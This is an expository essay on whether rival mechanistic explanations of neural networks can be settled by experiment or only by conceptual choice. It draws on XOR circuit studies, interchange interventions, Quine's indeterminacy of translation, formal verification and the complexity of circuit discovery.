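# Empirical and Conceptual Indeterminacy in Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks

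## Mechanistic explanations and two ways they can be left open

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by studying their internal computations. A mechanistic explanation describes how a network's parts and their causal interactions produce a behaviour. Two such explanations can contradict each other and still fit the available evidence equally well, which philosophers of science call underdetermination. Sometimes a further experiment would show which explanation is right. In other cases, words such as "implements" or "feature" may be too vague for any amount of measurement to settle the question.

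Even a very small network can produce the problem. The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two layers of three neurons to compute it. They picked out a part of the network that computes XOR on its own and listed the logic gates that its neurons might compute. Two hypothetical researchers, Ana and Ben, might each defend one entry on that list. Ana thinks the left neuron of the first layer computes NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and the middle neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. Ben thinks the left neuron computes NOR and the middle neuron computes NAND.

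| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On either view, the later neurons combine the two gates into "NAND is 1 and NOR is 0", which is XOR. Ana and Ben can disagree about the gates because a neuron's value is a number, and a researcher has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as 1. The left neuron's value is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. Ana's cut-off of −0.003 counts the top two levels as 1, which gives NAND, while Ben's cut-off of 0.321 counts only the top level, which gives NOR. The middle neuron allows the same choice, with a cut-off of 0.230 or 0.693. Both sets of gates agree with the neurons' values on all four inputs, and both give the right output. This leaves open whether one of the two researchers must be wrong.

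### What is inside a network, and what an explanation claims about it

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights automatically through many small corrections. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Language models use the same ingredients in a more elaborate layout called the transformer. Its attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons transform that information. Each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components take their input.

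*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adopts one view of training, in which a network acquires weights that implement algorithms that no programmer wrote, with different parts of the network responsible for different steps. Researchers then try to work out what the steps are, and the parts they discuss are mostly circuits and features. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour. A feature is a smaller unit of analysis that researchers take to carry information about something, such as the colour blue or the sentiment of a sentence.

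Single neurons make poor features because many respond strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often look for directions in activation space instead. This space has one axis per neuron, so a direction is a weighted mixture of many neurons' activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation predict the presence of some concept, and that changing the activation change the behaviour that goes with the concept. They caution that a direction that makes a language model refuse more or fewer requests may be only one of several internal structures involved in refusal.

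In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) adopt an account of mechanistic explanation from the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. On this account, a mechanistic explanation describes parts and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon, and so indicates how one might change the phenomenon by changing the parts. In the terms of Méloux and colleagues, such an explanation of a network has two components, *what* algorithm the network runs and *where* in the network each step takes place. An alignment map is a function that joins the two by translating the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. The cut-offs that Ana and Ben chose are part of their alignment maps. Ana and Ben agree about the *what*, since their gates combine into the same formula, but disagree about the *where*. Other readings among the 24 listed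 for this part of the network have different formulas as well.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the causes of a network's behaviour are known at the level of single numbers, because anyone with the weights can calculate every activation. This uncertainty is about which simple algorithm, if any, faithfully simplifies those numbers into an account that a person can follow. Further evidence about a network can therefore come from further computation on it, even though every component is already visible.

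### Two search strategies

Researchers look for explanations in one of two orders. One strategy, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. A circuit passes if it still gives the network's outputs when the rest of the network is removed. Its circuit error is the share of inputs on which its output differs from the network's. Researchers then assign a role to each unit in the circuit and check that the roles are consistent with the activations. Ana and Ben arrived at their readings this way.

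In the opposite order, "what-then-where", the researcher first guesses an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps, then searches the network for neurons or directions that behave like those steps. Sharkey and colleagues draw much the same distinction between "reverse engineering", where researchers start with components and look for their roles, and "concept-based interpretability", where they start with roles and look for the components.

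### Ablation and interchange interventions

Both strategies rely on interventions, in which a researcher sets some internal values by hand and observes what changes. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input. If the model's behaviour suffers, the part matters to that behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that this result shows little about what the part does, since different accounts of its role can predict the same damage.

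For example, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a two-neuron network by hand to compute AND, which is true only when both inputs are 1. Its neurons are H1 = x1·cos 20° − x2·sin 20° and H2 = x1·sin 20° + x2·cos 20°, and its output is true when H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above zero.

| Inputs (x1, x2) | H1 | H2 | H1 + H2 − 1.8 | Output |
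|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Setting H1 to zero on the input (1, 1) lowers the sum to −0.52, so the output becomes false. Setting H2 to zero instead lowers the sum to −1.20, with the same result. Both neurons are needed for a true output on this input, but the ablations don't show how their roles differ.

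An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is a stricter test. The researcher runs the network on a "source" input and records an internal value, then runs it on a "base" input with the recorded value in place of the usual one. The researcher does the same with the candidate algorithm and compares the two outputs. Suppose the candidate stores the first input in V1 and the second in V2, and outputs "V1 and V2". Suppose also that H1 corresponds to V1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, V1 changes to 1 in the algorithm, V2 is already 1, and the output is true. In the network, H1 becomes 0.60 while H2 stays at 0.94, the sum is −0.26, and the output is false, so the candidate fails on this pair.

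Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such pairs on which the outputs match. Four bases and four sources make sixteen pairs here, and no other pair mismatches, so the IIA for V1 is 15/16, or about 94%. Rotating the axes by 20° undoes the rotation in the weights, so each rotated value exactly equals one of the inputs. When we intervene on these values instead, all sixteen pairs match. The two scores differ only because the alignment map changed. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network under an alignment map when interventions matched by that map always have matching effects.

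In larger networks, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method for which Geiger and colleagues devised the example, starts from a candidate algorithm and looks for directions in activation space that can serve as its variables. It adjusts the directions in many small steps, each bringing the network's outputs under interchange interventions closer to the algorithm's.

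Interchange interventions also bear on the dispute between Ana and Ben. Suppose we run the XOR network on (0, 1) but give the left neuron the activation it has on (0, 0). If that neuron computes NAND, as Ana thinks, its gate value is 1 on both inputs and the output should stay at 1. If it computes NOR, its gate value rises from 0 to 1, so NAND and NOR are both 1 and the output should fall to 0. Méloux and colleagues ran interchange interventions on this network in a what-then-where search over formulas for XOR. In the placements that earned a perfect IIA, the left neuron, wherever it appears, stands for OR or its negation NOR, and the middle neuron stands for AND or its negation NAND. These placements include Ben's arrangement but not Ana's. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the interventions ran on the whole network, while the two readings concern a part of it in isolation. Four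 different formulas also earned perfect scores, so Ben's reading still has rivals.

### Empirical and conceptual indeterminacy

The number of hairs on a person's head is unknown until somebody counts them, but there is a correct answer. Suppose the count is 3,000. Whether that person is bald may still have no answer, and learning more about their hair would not settle it, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary and this is a borderline case.

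Mechanistic explanations of neural networks can be left open in two ways. The choice between explanations is empirically indeterminate when it is still open but further evidence, including further computation on the network, could settle it. It is conceptually indeterminate when no fact about the network would settle it, because the concepts used in the explanations do not determine an answer.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides an empirical case in real language models. It examines whether models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for a plain copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. The circuits for rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different connections. Two explanations fitted that finding.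 The models might have specialised mechanisms, or they might have one mechanism with many interchangeable connections, from which the search method happened to keep different ones each time. Further experiments favoured the single mechanism. Each circuit also worked on words of the other frequencies, and a core of connections common to most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and there the same tests did find two mechanisms. The tests could still have missed very small differences, or differences at a finer grain than connections between components.

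The conceptual case comes from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10, and asked at which layer it had already added X to Y. In the early layers the three numbers are still separate, and by layer 11 the whole sum is complete. In between, the hypothesis "X + Y first, then Z" fits better than the other two orders of addition, but its IIA is well short of 100%. Some of what remains open is empirical. A better alignment map might raise the score, and Pîslar and colleagues got a closer fit by letting different algorithms account for different inputs. But there are only 1,000 possible inputs, so a computer can test all one million pairs of base and source. Suppose someone has done this and exhausted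 the search for better maps, and the score for some middle layer is still 80%. We could still ask whether that layer implements the addition of X and Y.

Under a strict definition of "implements", the answer would be no. But Geiger and colleagues concede that the exact relation rarely holds in practice, so trained networks would hardly ever implement anything under that definition. A looser definition needs a threshold, and neither the million results nor the ordinary meaning of "implements" determines one. Philosophers who work on the question also do not expect a sharp line everywhere. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat "computational model" itself as a concept that has no defining conditions and that people grasp through typical examples.

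This report uses the labels "empirical" and "conceptual" indeterminacy for convenience, but the literature usually draws the distinction in other terms. "Underdetermination" is the broadest of these. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses it for incompatible explanations that are equally consistent with all available evidence, and proposes using new interventions to narrow the choice. Its example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which nobody can tell apart until a magnet comes near. "Non-identifiability", a term from statistics, means that a set of criteria fails to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues use it for their XOR results. Neither term specifies whether better evidence would help. When it would not, philosophers speak of vagueness or say that there is "no fact of the matter", a phrase that goes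 back to debates around W. V. Quine.

The type of indeterminacy determines what a researcher should do next. When it is empirical, the next step is to run more experiments. Ana and Ben should swap an activation before they argue about definitions, and anyone who dismisses their dispute as a matter of taste would miss a result that is easy to get. When the indeterminacy is conceptual, researchers have to decide what "implements" will mean or state what the explanation is for. Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to divide a network into parts depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. An 80% match might be good enough for a rough forecast of how the adding network behaves but useless to an engineer who needs every edit to work. The same network can require both experiments and a decision about terms. The swap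 can show that the left XOR neuron fits NOR better than NAND, but whether a neuron with three levels of activation is a logic gate at all depends on how far a "gate" is allowed to depart from two clean values.

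## Telling missing evidence from a missing fact

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to tell missing evidence from a missing fact, mostly in physics and in translation between languages. Their arguments can be combined into a test that works on neural networks, where the underlying facts are much easier to access than in either of those subjects.

### When the data do not decide

Underdetermination is often temporary. The larger circuits for rare words could be explained either by specialised copying mechanisms or by a single shared one, until Bayat Makou and colleagues ran further experiments. Philosophers call this transient underdetermination, meaning that the present data fit both explanations but later data may rule one out. Underdetermination is permanent when no one could ever gather data that would rule one out. At any given moment the two kinds look alike, because in both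 cases a researcher has two explanations and no result that favours one over the other.

Transient underdetermination accompanies empirical indeterminacy, but permanent underdetermination can accompany either kind, because evidence can be permanently missing whether or not there is a fact to find. Nobody will ever find out how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, yet there was a number. Whether that number made him bald may have had no answer, even for someone who had counted the hairs.

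In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Larry Laudan (1990) argues that philosophers and sociologists have made far too much of underdetermination. Laudan grants that for any finite body of evidence, indefinitely many conflicting theories logically imply it, but a theory can imply the evidence without being well supported by it. Suppose a researcher tests the adding version of GPT-2 small on 900 of its 1,000 possible inputs, and it gets every sum right. One hypothesis is that it always adds correctly. Another is that it adds correctly on those 900 inputs and answers "7" on the remaining hundred. Both imply the results, but hardly anyone would call them equally credible. To show that they are, one would have to check all the rules by which scientists reasonably prefer one theory to another and find that none favors either hypothesis. Laudan objects that the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000),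 whose work inspired much of the debate, examined only one such rule, which is to reject any theory with a known counterexample.

Quine claimed that a person may hold on to any theory whatever the evidence. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and finds none there, can decide that "Elm Street" now means Oak Street, which has some. Laudan answers that this person has kept the sentence but given up the theory. A more serious way to defend a theory is to blame another assumption behind the test. If an activation swap went against Ana's NAND hypothesis, she could redefine "NAND", just as the person in the example redefined "Elm Street". She could instead suggest that the swap had pushed the later neurons into a state they never reach in normal operation, which would be a new empirical claim that she could check by looking at the activations.

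Laudan's objection rules out many rival explanations that merely fit the data, but it has less force against two explanations that predict the same result for every possible measurement. We might still prefer the simpler one, but it is unclear whether it is more likely to be true or only easier to use. This is one of the points on which realists and pluralists about explanation disagree.

### Quine on physics and translation

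Quine thought the choice between rival translations of a language was open in a quite different way from the choice between rival theories in physics. A linguist might hear speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. One translation manual renders this as "There's a rabbit", and another as "There are undetached rabbit parts". Asking the speakers whether this gavagai is the same as that one won't decide between the manuals, because the second can translate "is the same as" by "belongs to the same animal as" and fit the same answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains, changes in what the nouns refer to and changes in the predicates can cancel out, so that whole sentences keep their overall significance. Both manuals then allow equally fluent conversation, which is all Quine thought successful translation required.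 He concluded that both are correct and that there is no fact of the matter between them.

Quine treated physics differently. Two complete physical theories might imply exactly the same observations, but on his usual view the world still either conforms to a clear hypothesis about its hidden nature or does not. Alexander George's *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014) traces this difference to what each kind of hypothesis is about. A physical hypothesis is about hidden processes that produce the observations. A hypothesis about what a foreign word refers to is, for Quine, only a claim about how to pair a foreign speaker's words with ours so as to fit the speaker's behaviour. If two pairings fit equally well, no further fact behind the behaviour makes one of them correct and the other wrong.

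This distinction rests on a physical criterion. For Quine, a difference between two claims is factual only if some physical difference goes with it, so there is no fact of the matter between two theories that are compatible with exactly the same physical facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the criterion with beliefs. Most beliefs correspond to states of a person's nerves, which exist whether or not anyone has evidence of them. Quine allowed for exceptions, such as a professed belief in the nobility of man that is hard to distinguish from lip service. In such a case, there may be nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing in what the person would do under any circumstances, that determines whether the belief is real. If so, even a perfect brain scan could not settle the question.

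A strict reading of the criterion covers only theories that would fit the same physical facts however the world had turned out, while a loose reading covers any two theories that both fit the actual physical facts. The rabbit manuals meet the criterion only on the loose reading, because one manual might have fitted and the other failed if the speakers had used their words differently. The loose reading is also the useful one for neural networks, because learning that only one of two explanations would fit a network with different weights doesn't help someone choose between them for the network they are studying.

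The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1969 that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. He argued that evidence leaves theories of language open just as it does theories of physics, and that Quine had given no good reason to treat the two differently. *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (1984) describes the exchange that followed. Quine's defenders replied that physics has facts that make a claim true or false, whether or not anyone can know them, while translation has none. The critics answered that translation does have such facts and that linguists study them. The defenders responded that linguists rely on "meanings", the notion in dispute.

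On George's reading, Quine has a better reply. A critic who believes in a hidden fact about what "gavagai" refers to should explain what that fact consists in, beyond the fit with behaviour. This doesn't prove Quine right, since Chomsky had a candidate, the mental grammar he held that speakers have. But it is fair to ask believers in such a fact to describe it, and its deniers to examine the facts that might have settled what the word refers to. George thinks that Quine never managed the second task. A correct translation manual has to fit the occasions on which speakers assent to sentences, and Quine had no satisfactory account of which observable behaviour counts as assent.

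Another critic, Roger Gibson, charged Quine in the 1980s with a contradiction. Two complete physical theories might fit all observations but conflict with each other. Quine had said in some places that only one of them would be true and in others that both would be. If only one is true, truth goes beyond anything that observation could reveal, which is awkward for an empiricist. If both are true, physics is in the same position as translation, and the contrast Quine drew between them disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confirms that Quine wavered. He called it "sectarian" to count only one's own theory as true and "ecumenical" to count both, and late in life he said he had settled on the sectarian view. He also thought that little depended on the choice, since neither attitude gives anyone a reason to doubt the theory they already hold. His reply accepts that truth goes beyond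 what observation could reveal, which is the problem Gibson raised for the sectarian view, so it does not remove the dilemma.

The dilemma does not arise for neural networks. It arises in physics because physicists could have rival theories of the most basic level of reality. Researchers who study a network disagree only about higher-level descriptions of it, much as two translators might disagree after agreeing on all of physics. We can therefore use Quine's criterion without taking sides on physics, replacing the physical facts with the network's weights, its activations and the effects of interventions.

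### A test for two rival explanations

Given two explanations that seem to conflict, a researcher can go through four steps.

1. Fix the behaviour and the range of inputs. An explanation of how a model adds numbers from 1 to 10 does not cover the number 11.
2. Fix what the key words mean. This includes how close a match "implements" requires and which alignment maps are allowed.
3. List every possible measurement and intervention, whether or not anyone can afford to carry it out.
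4. Ask whether any result on the list would favour one explanation over the other.

If some result would favour one of two explanations over the other, the choice between them is empirically indeterminate until somebody obtains that result. A result can favour one explanation without strictly ruling out the other, as Laudan pointed out. If no result would favour either, more evidence won't help. The two may then be the same explanation in different words, as when someone changes the spelling of one term throughout a theory. Otherwise the choice is conceptually indeterminate. Fixing the meanings of the terms in advance prevents anyone from changing them partway through. If the researchers can't agree on the meanings, they can repeat these checks under each proposed meaning. If the answer changes with the meaning, that suggests the disagreement is conceptual.

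Image classifiers provide a case that an experiment can decide. Suppose a circuit of sixteen filters, which are small pattern detectors a network applies across an image, gives the same answers as the whole network on a sample of photographs. One explanation is that these filters account for the network's answers on those photographs and on every slightly altered version of them. The other is that the network also relies on other filters, and the match on the sample was partly luck. The behaviour is the set of scores the network assigns to the possible categories, and the range is every image within a certain small distance of the photographs. The sixteen filters account for the behaviour if the circuit's scores stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's when the other filters are set to zero. A single image in the range on which the scores differ by more than that would refute the first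 explanation.

The range contains infinitely many images, so nobody can test them all. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead used a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both received the same image, and used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than the tolerance. They then compared two ways of finding circuits. Both start with the whole network and remove one component at a time as long as the remainder still matches, but they tested the match on sampled images in one method and required a proof in the other.

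| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the whole range | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits held across the range, as the proofs guaranteed. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, with about 19 filters instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. The more ambitious explanation was therefore false for most of the sampled circuits, and discussing what a circuit is would not have shown this.

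Geiger and colleagues describe two explanations of a device that are much harder to tell apart by experiment. The device receives four inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the inputs match within both the first pair and the second pair, or within neither. According to the "comparing" explanation, the device computes B1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B2, which is 1 if the second pair matches, and outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. According to the "copying" explanation, it computes D1, which is also 1 if the first pair matches, but calculates the final answer D2 directly from all four inputs and copies D2 to the output. The two explanations seem to conflict, since B1 helps produce the output and D1 does not.

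Every state in one description nevertheless corresponds to exactly one state in the other. B1 always equals D1, and B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal. The table shows the device with the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, undisturbed and after each of two interventions.

| | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervention P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervention Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

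A supporter of the comparing explanation can point to P, which changes B1 alone and flips the output. A supporter of the copying explanation will reply that P changed both D1 and D2, and that the change in D2 flipped the output. The supporter of copying can point to Q, which changes D1 alone and leaves the output as it was. But in the comparing description, Q changed both B1 and B2, and the two effects cancelled. The supporters disagree about which interventions count as changing one thing. Further interventions will not settle this, because each one can be described in both vocabularies and both descriptions predict the same output. The supporters are like two linguists with different translation manuals for "gavagai".

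This result depends on our choice at the second step to allow any one-to-one recoding of the device's states. Researchers could instead require each variable to have its own separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand, with eight neurons between its inputs and its output, in which one pair of neurons serves as B1 and another pair as B2. Resetting the first pair alone can flip the output, so that pair cannot be the idle D1 of the copying explanation. Under the narrower rule, this experiment counts against copying with that assignment of neurons. However, no experiment on the network could determine whether researchers should adopt that rule.

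### Does full access leave only conceptual questions?

Neuroscientists can record from only a small part of a brain at a time. Geiger and colleagues ask what would remain to be explained if neuroscientists could record and alter all of it, and observe that researchers who study artificial networks often already can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these researchers to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. They can observe a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene anywhere.

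There is a quick argument that all the indeterminacy remaining in mechanistic explanations is conceptual. On this view, researchers lack no evidence because they can read every weight and run any intervention. If two explanations of a network still compete, the reason must therefore lie in the concepts.

The argument is mistaken because we can have a network's weights without knowing everything that follows from them. Chess players know all the rules of chess, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. That question has a definite answer, and our ignorance of it isn't due to any vagueness in the word "win". Many questions about networks also have definite answers that we don't know, and some of those answers may be impossible for any computer to work out.

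A researcher might ask whether a network of 300 neurons contains a circuit of at most 20 neurons that gives the network's output on a particular input by itself. Checking one candidate is easy, but there are roughly 10³¹ of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that questions of this type are NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, no method can answer these questions on every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The difficulty remains in shallower networks, and for many of these questions even an approximate answer is hard to find, under several definitions of "approximate". The paper also distinguishes local circuits, which have to match the network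 on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which have to match it on all possible inputs, and some of the global questions are even harder.

These results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuits by solving another problem that is hard in the worst case, and point out that modern programs often solve it quickly. Some less ambitious questions are also feasible on any network. Adolfi and colleagues show how to find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network with 1,000 components needs about ten. But the quick argument was meant to cover all remaining indeterminacy, so one hard question is enough to refute it. The weights determine whether the 20-neuron circuit exists. If nobody can find out, the evidence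 is missing for lack of computing power, and redefining "circuit" would not answer the original question.

Even when each computation is quick, researchers can seldom try every input, as they can for the adding task. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts just ten of these long. Two explanations can therefore agree on every text tried so far and still differ on an untested one. Interventions have the same limitation. An ablation usually replaces a part's value with zero or an average, although the part could have taken many other values. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits found by ablation against the whole range of values that the removed parts take on nearby images. Depending on the images, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros still held, as did 33% to 63% of those found with averages. Verifiers can check such ranges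 in full for small networks, but Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle the most advanced models. Claims about all inputs to those models therefore rest on samples and are open to ordinary empirical doubt.

A defender of the quick argument might point out that a complete explanation of a network's output is always available, namely a record of every step in the calculation that leads from the input to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation." It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output on that input. No one could reasonably dispute it, so any further disagreement might seem to be about wording.

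In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the straightforward explanation, a record of every step in the computation, does well by some standards and badly by others. It is causal, precise and accurate, and a single wrong step would refute it. But it is as complex as the network itself. For GPT-2 small, the record for one fragment of text would contain more than a hundred million multiplications. Because it treats every input separately, it doesn't show what two sums have in common or predict anything about a new input. It also doesn't show which steps matter, since a slight change to a single weight usually makes no difference to the model's performance. Lillicrap and Kording made the same complaint about image classifiers in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). After training, we have a complete description of the network, but we still cannot explain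 how it recognises a cat except by pointing to the weights.

Researchers who disagree about a network accept the same straightforward explanation of it but dispute shorter accounts, which leave things out. Whether a shorter account still predicts the network's behaviour is an empirical question, and often an open one. How much it can leave out and still count as the network's algorithm is at least partly a conceptual question. Researchers with access to every step of the computation still have to test whether the account predicts the network's behaviour, and that access does not settle what counts as its algorithm.

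A weaker version of the argument survives. If someone had carried out every relevant computation and two explanations of the network's internal workings still fitted equally well, no deeper fact about the network could decide between them. In this respect networks differ from the physical world as Quine usually described it. The conclusion holds only for explanations that are purely about the network. If an explanation also mentions the training examples that made some component useful, as some accounts of what internal states represent do, the answer may lie in records that a company has since deleted. Researchers also cannot use the weaker version to identify today which disputes would remain after all that computation. To do that, they have to go through the four steps case by case.

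### Three sources of conceptual indeterminacy

Disputes that no experiment would settle can have different causes, which call for different remedies. One cause is vagueness, as with "bald", or with "implements" when a layer matches an algorithm well but imperfectly. Philosophers have several competing theories of why it can be unclear whether such words apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take up Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that nobody ever interprets a neural network outright, only at a given scale of precision. They add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. Quine left vague words to everyday speech. He thought "knowledge", for example, was useful in conversation but too imprecise for technical work. A researcher can follow him by reporting the score, the alignment map and the inputs without saying whether the layer implements the algorithm.

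Indeterminacy can also arise when a word has several acceptable meanings, each of them precise. Researchers often look for the "minimal" circuit behind a behaviour, meaning one without superfluous parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four definitions of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network of six parts that receives two inputs, x1 and x2. Part v1 passes on x2. Parts v2 and v3 each pass on x1. Parts v4 and v5 each compute the XOR of x1 and x2, and v6 always gives 0. The output is the XOR of all six parts, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicated parts cancel, so the output always equals x2. A circuit counts as correct if it gives x2 for all four possible combinations of inputs.

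| Definition | What a correct circuit must satisfy | A circuit that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts spoils the output | all six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part spoils the output | v1, v2 and v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts spoils the output | v2 and v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

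The trio v1, v2 and v3 is not subset-minimal, because it still gives x2 when v2 and v3 are both removed. The pair v2 and v4 is subset-minimal, even though v1 alone also gives x2. Suppose one researcher says that the minimal circuit computes x1 and then cancels it out, and another says that it simply passes on x2. Both may know everything about this network, including what each of its 64 possible subsets does, and still disagree because they define "minimal" differently. Once they choose one definition, the facts determine which circuits qualify. A cut-off score would not help them, because neither definition is vague.

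The third origin is freedom in choosing units or labels. The comparing and copying explanations divide the same states of a device into different variables, as the two manuals for "gavagai" divide the same scene into rabbits or rabbit parts. Neither explanation is a borderline case, and their supporters could agree on the definition of every word except those that determine what counts as one variable. They can make progress by naming the interventions they care about. If an engineer can reset only certain groups of neurons, it makes sense to choose variables that correspond to those groups.

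We are also free to choose labels in Ana and Ben's network, even after experiments have counted against Ana's reading. The left neuron scored perfectly as both NOR and OR. It computes NOR if we call its highest level of activation 1 and the two lower levels 0, and OR if we reverse those labels. (Reversing the labels on a gate's inputs as well can turn AND into OR.) The later steps of the formula change to match, from "NAND is 1 and NOR is 0" to "NAND is 1 and OR is 1", and every activation swap has the same result as before. A researcher who reports which levels count as 1 can use either name.

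## Many circuits for one behaviour

Ana and Ben are arguing about one circuit, but their XOR network contains 58 others that also compute XOR on their own. Méloux and colleagues found 114,230 consistent ways to read those 59 circuits as logic gates. Counts like this are striking evidence that mechanistic explanations are underdetermined, but they are hard to interpret because they include both rival explanations that the next experiment would rule out and additional circuits that really are in the network.

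### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually stop searching once they have one explanation that works. Méloux and colleagues instead checked every candidate, which is possible only in very small networks, to see whether only one would meet the usual criteria. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if both use the same explanatory strategy but either give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

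For the where-then-what strategy, a program listed every subset of neurons and connections with at least one path from input to output, then ran each of these circuits alone. A circuit is "perfect" if its circuit error is zero, meaning that its output matches the network's on every test input.

The program then looked for consistent mappings from each perfect circuit's activations to the values of logic gates. A mapping is consistent if translating a neuron's activation into 0 or 1 always gives the same value as translating the previous layer's activations and applying the neuron's gate to the results. The program searched layer by layer. At each neuron it tried every cut-off that separates the activations, recorded which gates would fit, and continued with each possibility until it reached the output or nothing fit.

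Ana and Ben's circuit can be read in 24 ways. Each of its two first-layer neurons allows two cut-offs, which makes four pairs of gates. Reading both neurons as NAND fails because the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would then produce the same first-layer outputs, although XOR gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Reading both as NOR fails in the same way for (0, 1) and (1, 1). The two remaining pairs are Ana's and Ben's, and each allows 12 readings of the last three neurons.

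For the what-then-where strategy, the program listed the 56 formulas for XOR that are built from AND, OR and negation and nested at most three deep. It then tried each formula's intermediate gates on every possible group of neurons and measured the IIA of each placement. In Ana and Ben's network, four formulas had placements with a perfect IIA, 12 in total.

Another XOR network of the same size had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in all. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate formulas on that network but found 159 perfect placements, some for each formula. They counted only "minimal" placements, meaning those that no other perfect placement extends.

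### Spare capacity

The counts grow quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on single logic gates and varied the number of neurons in each of the two hidden layers from two to five. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit-reading counts are underestimates, because the program searched only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network and never spread a gate over several neurons.

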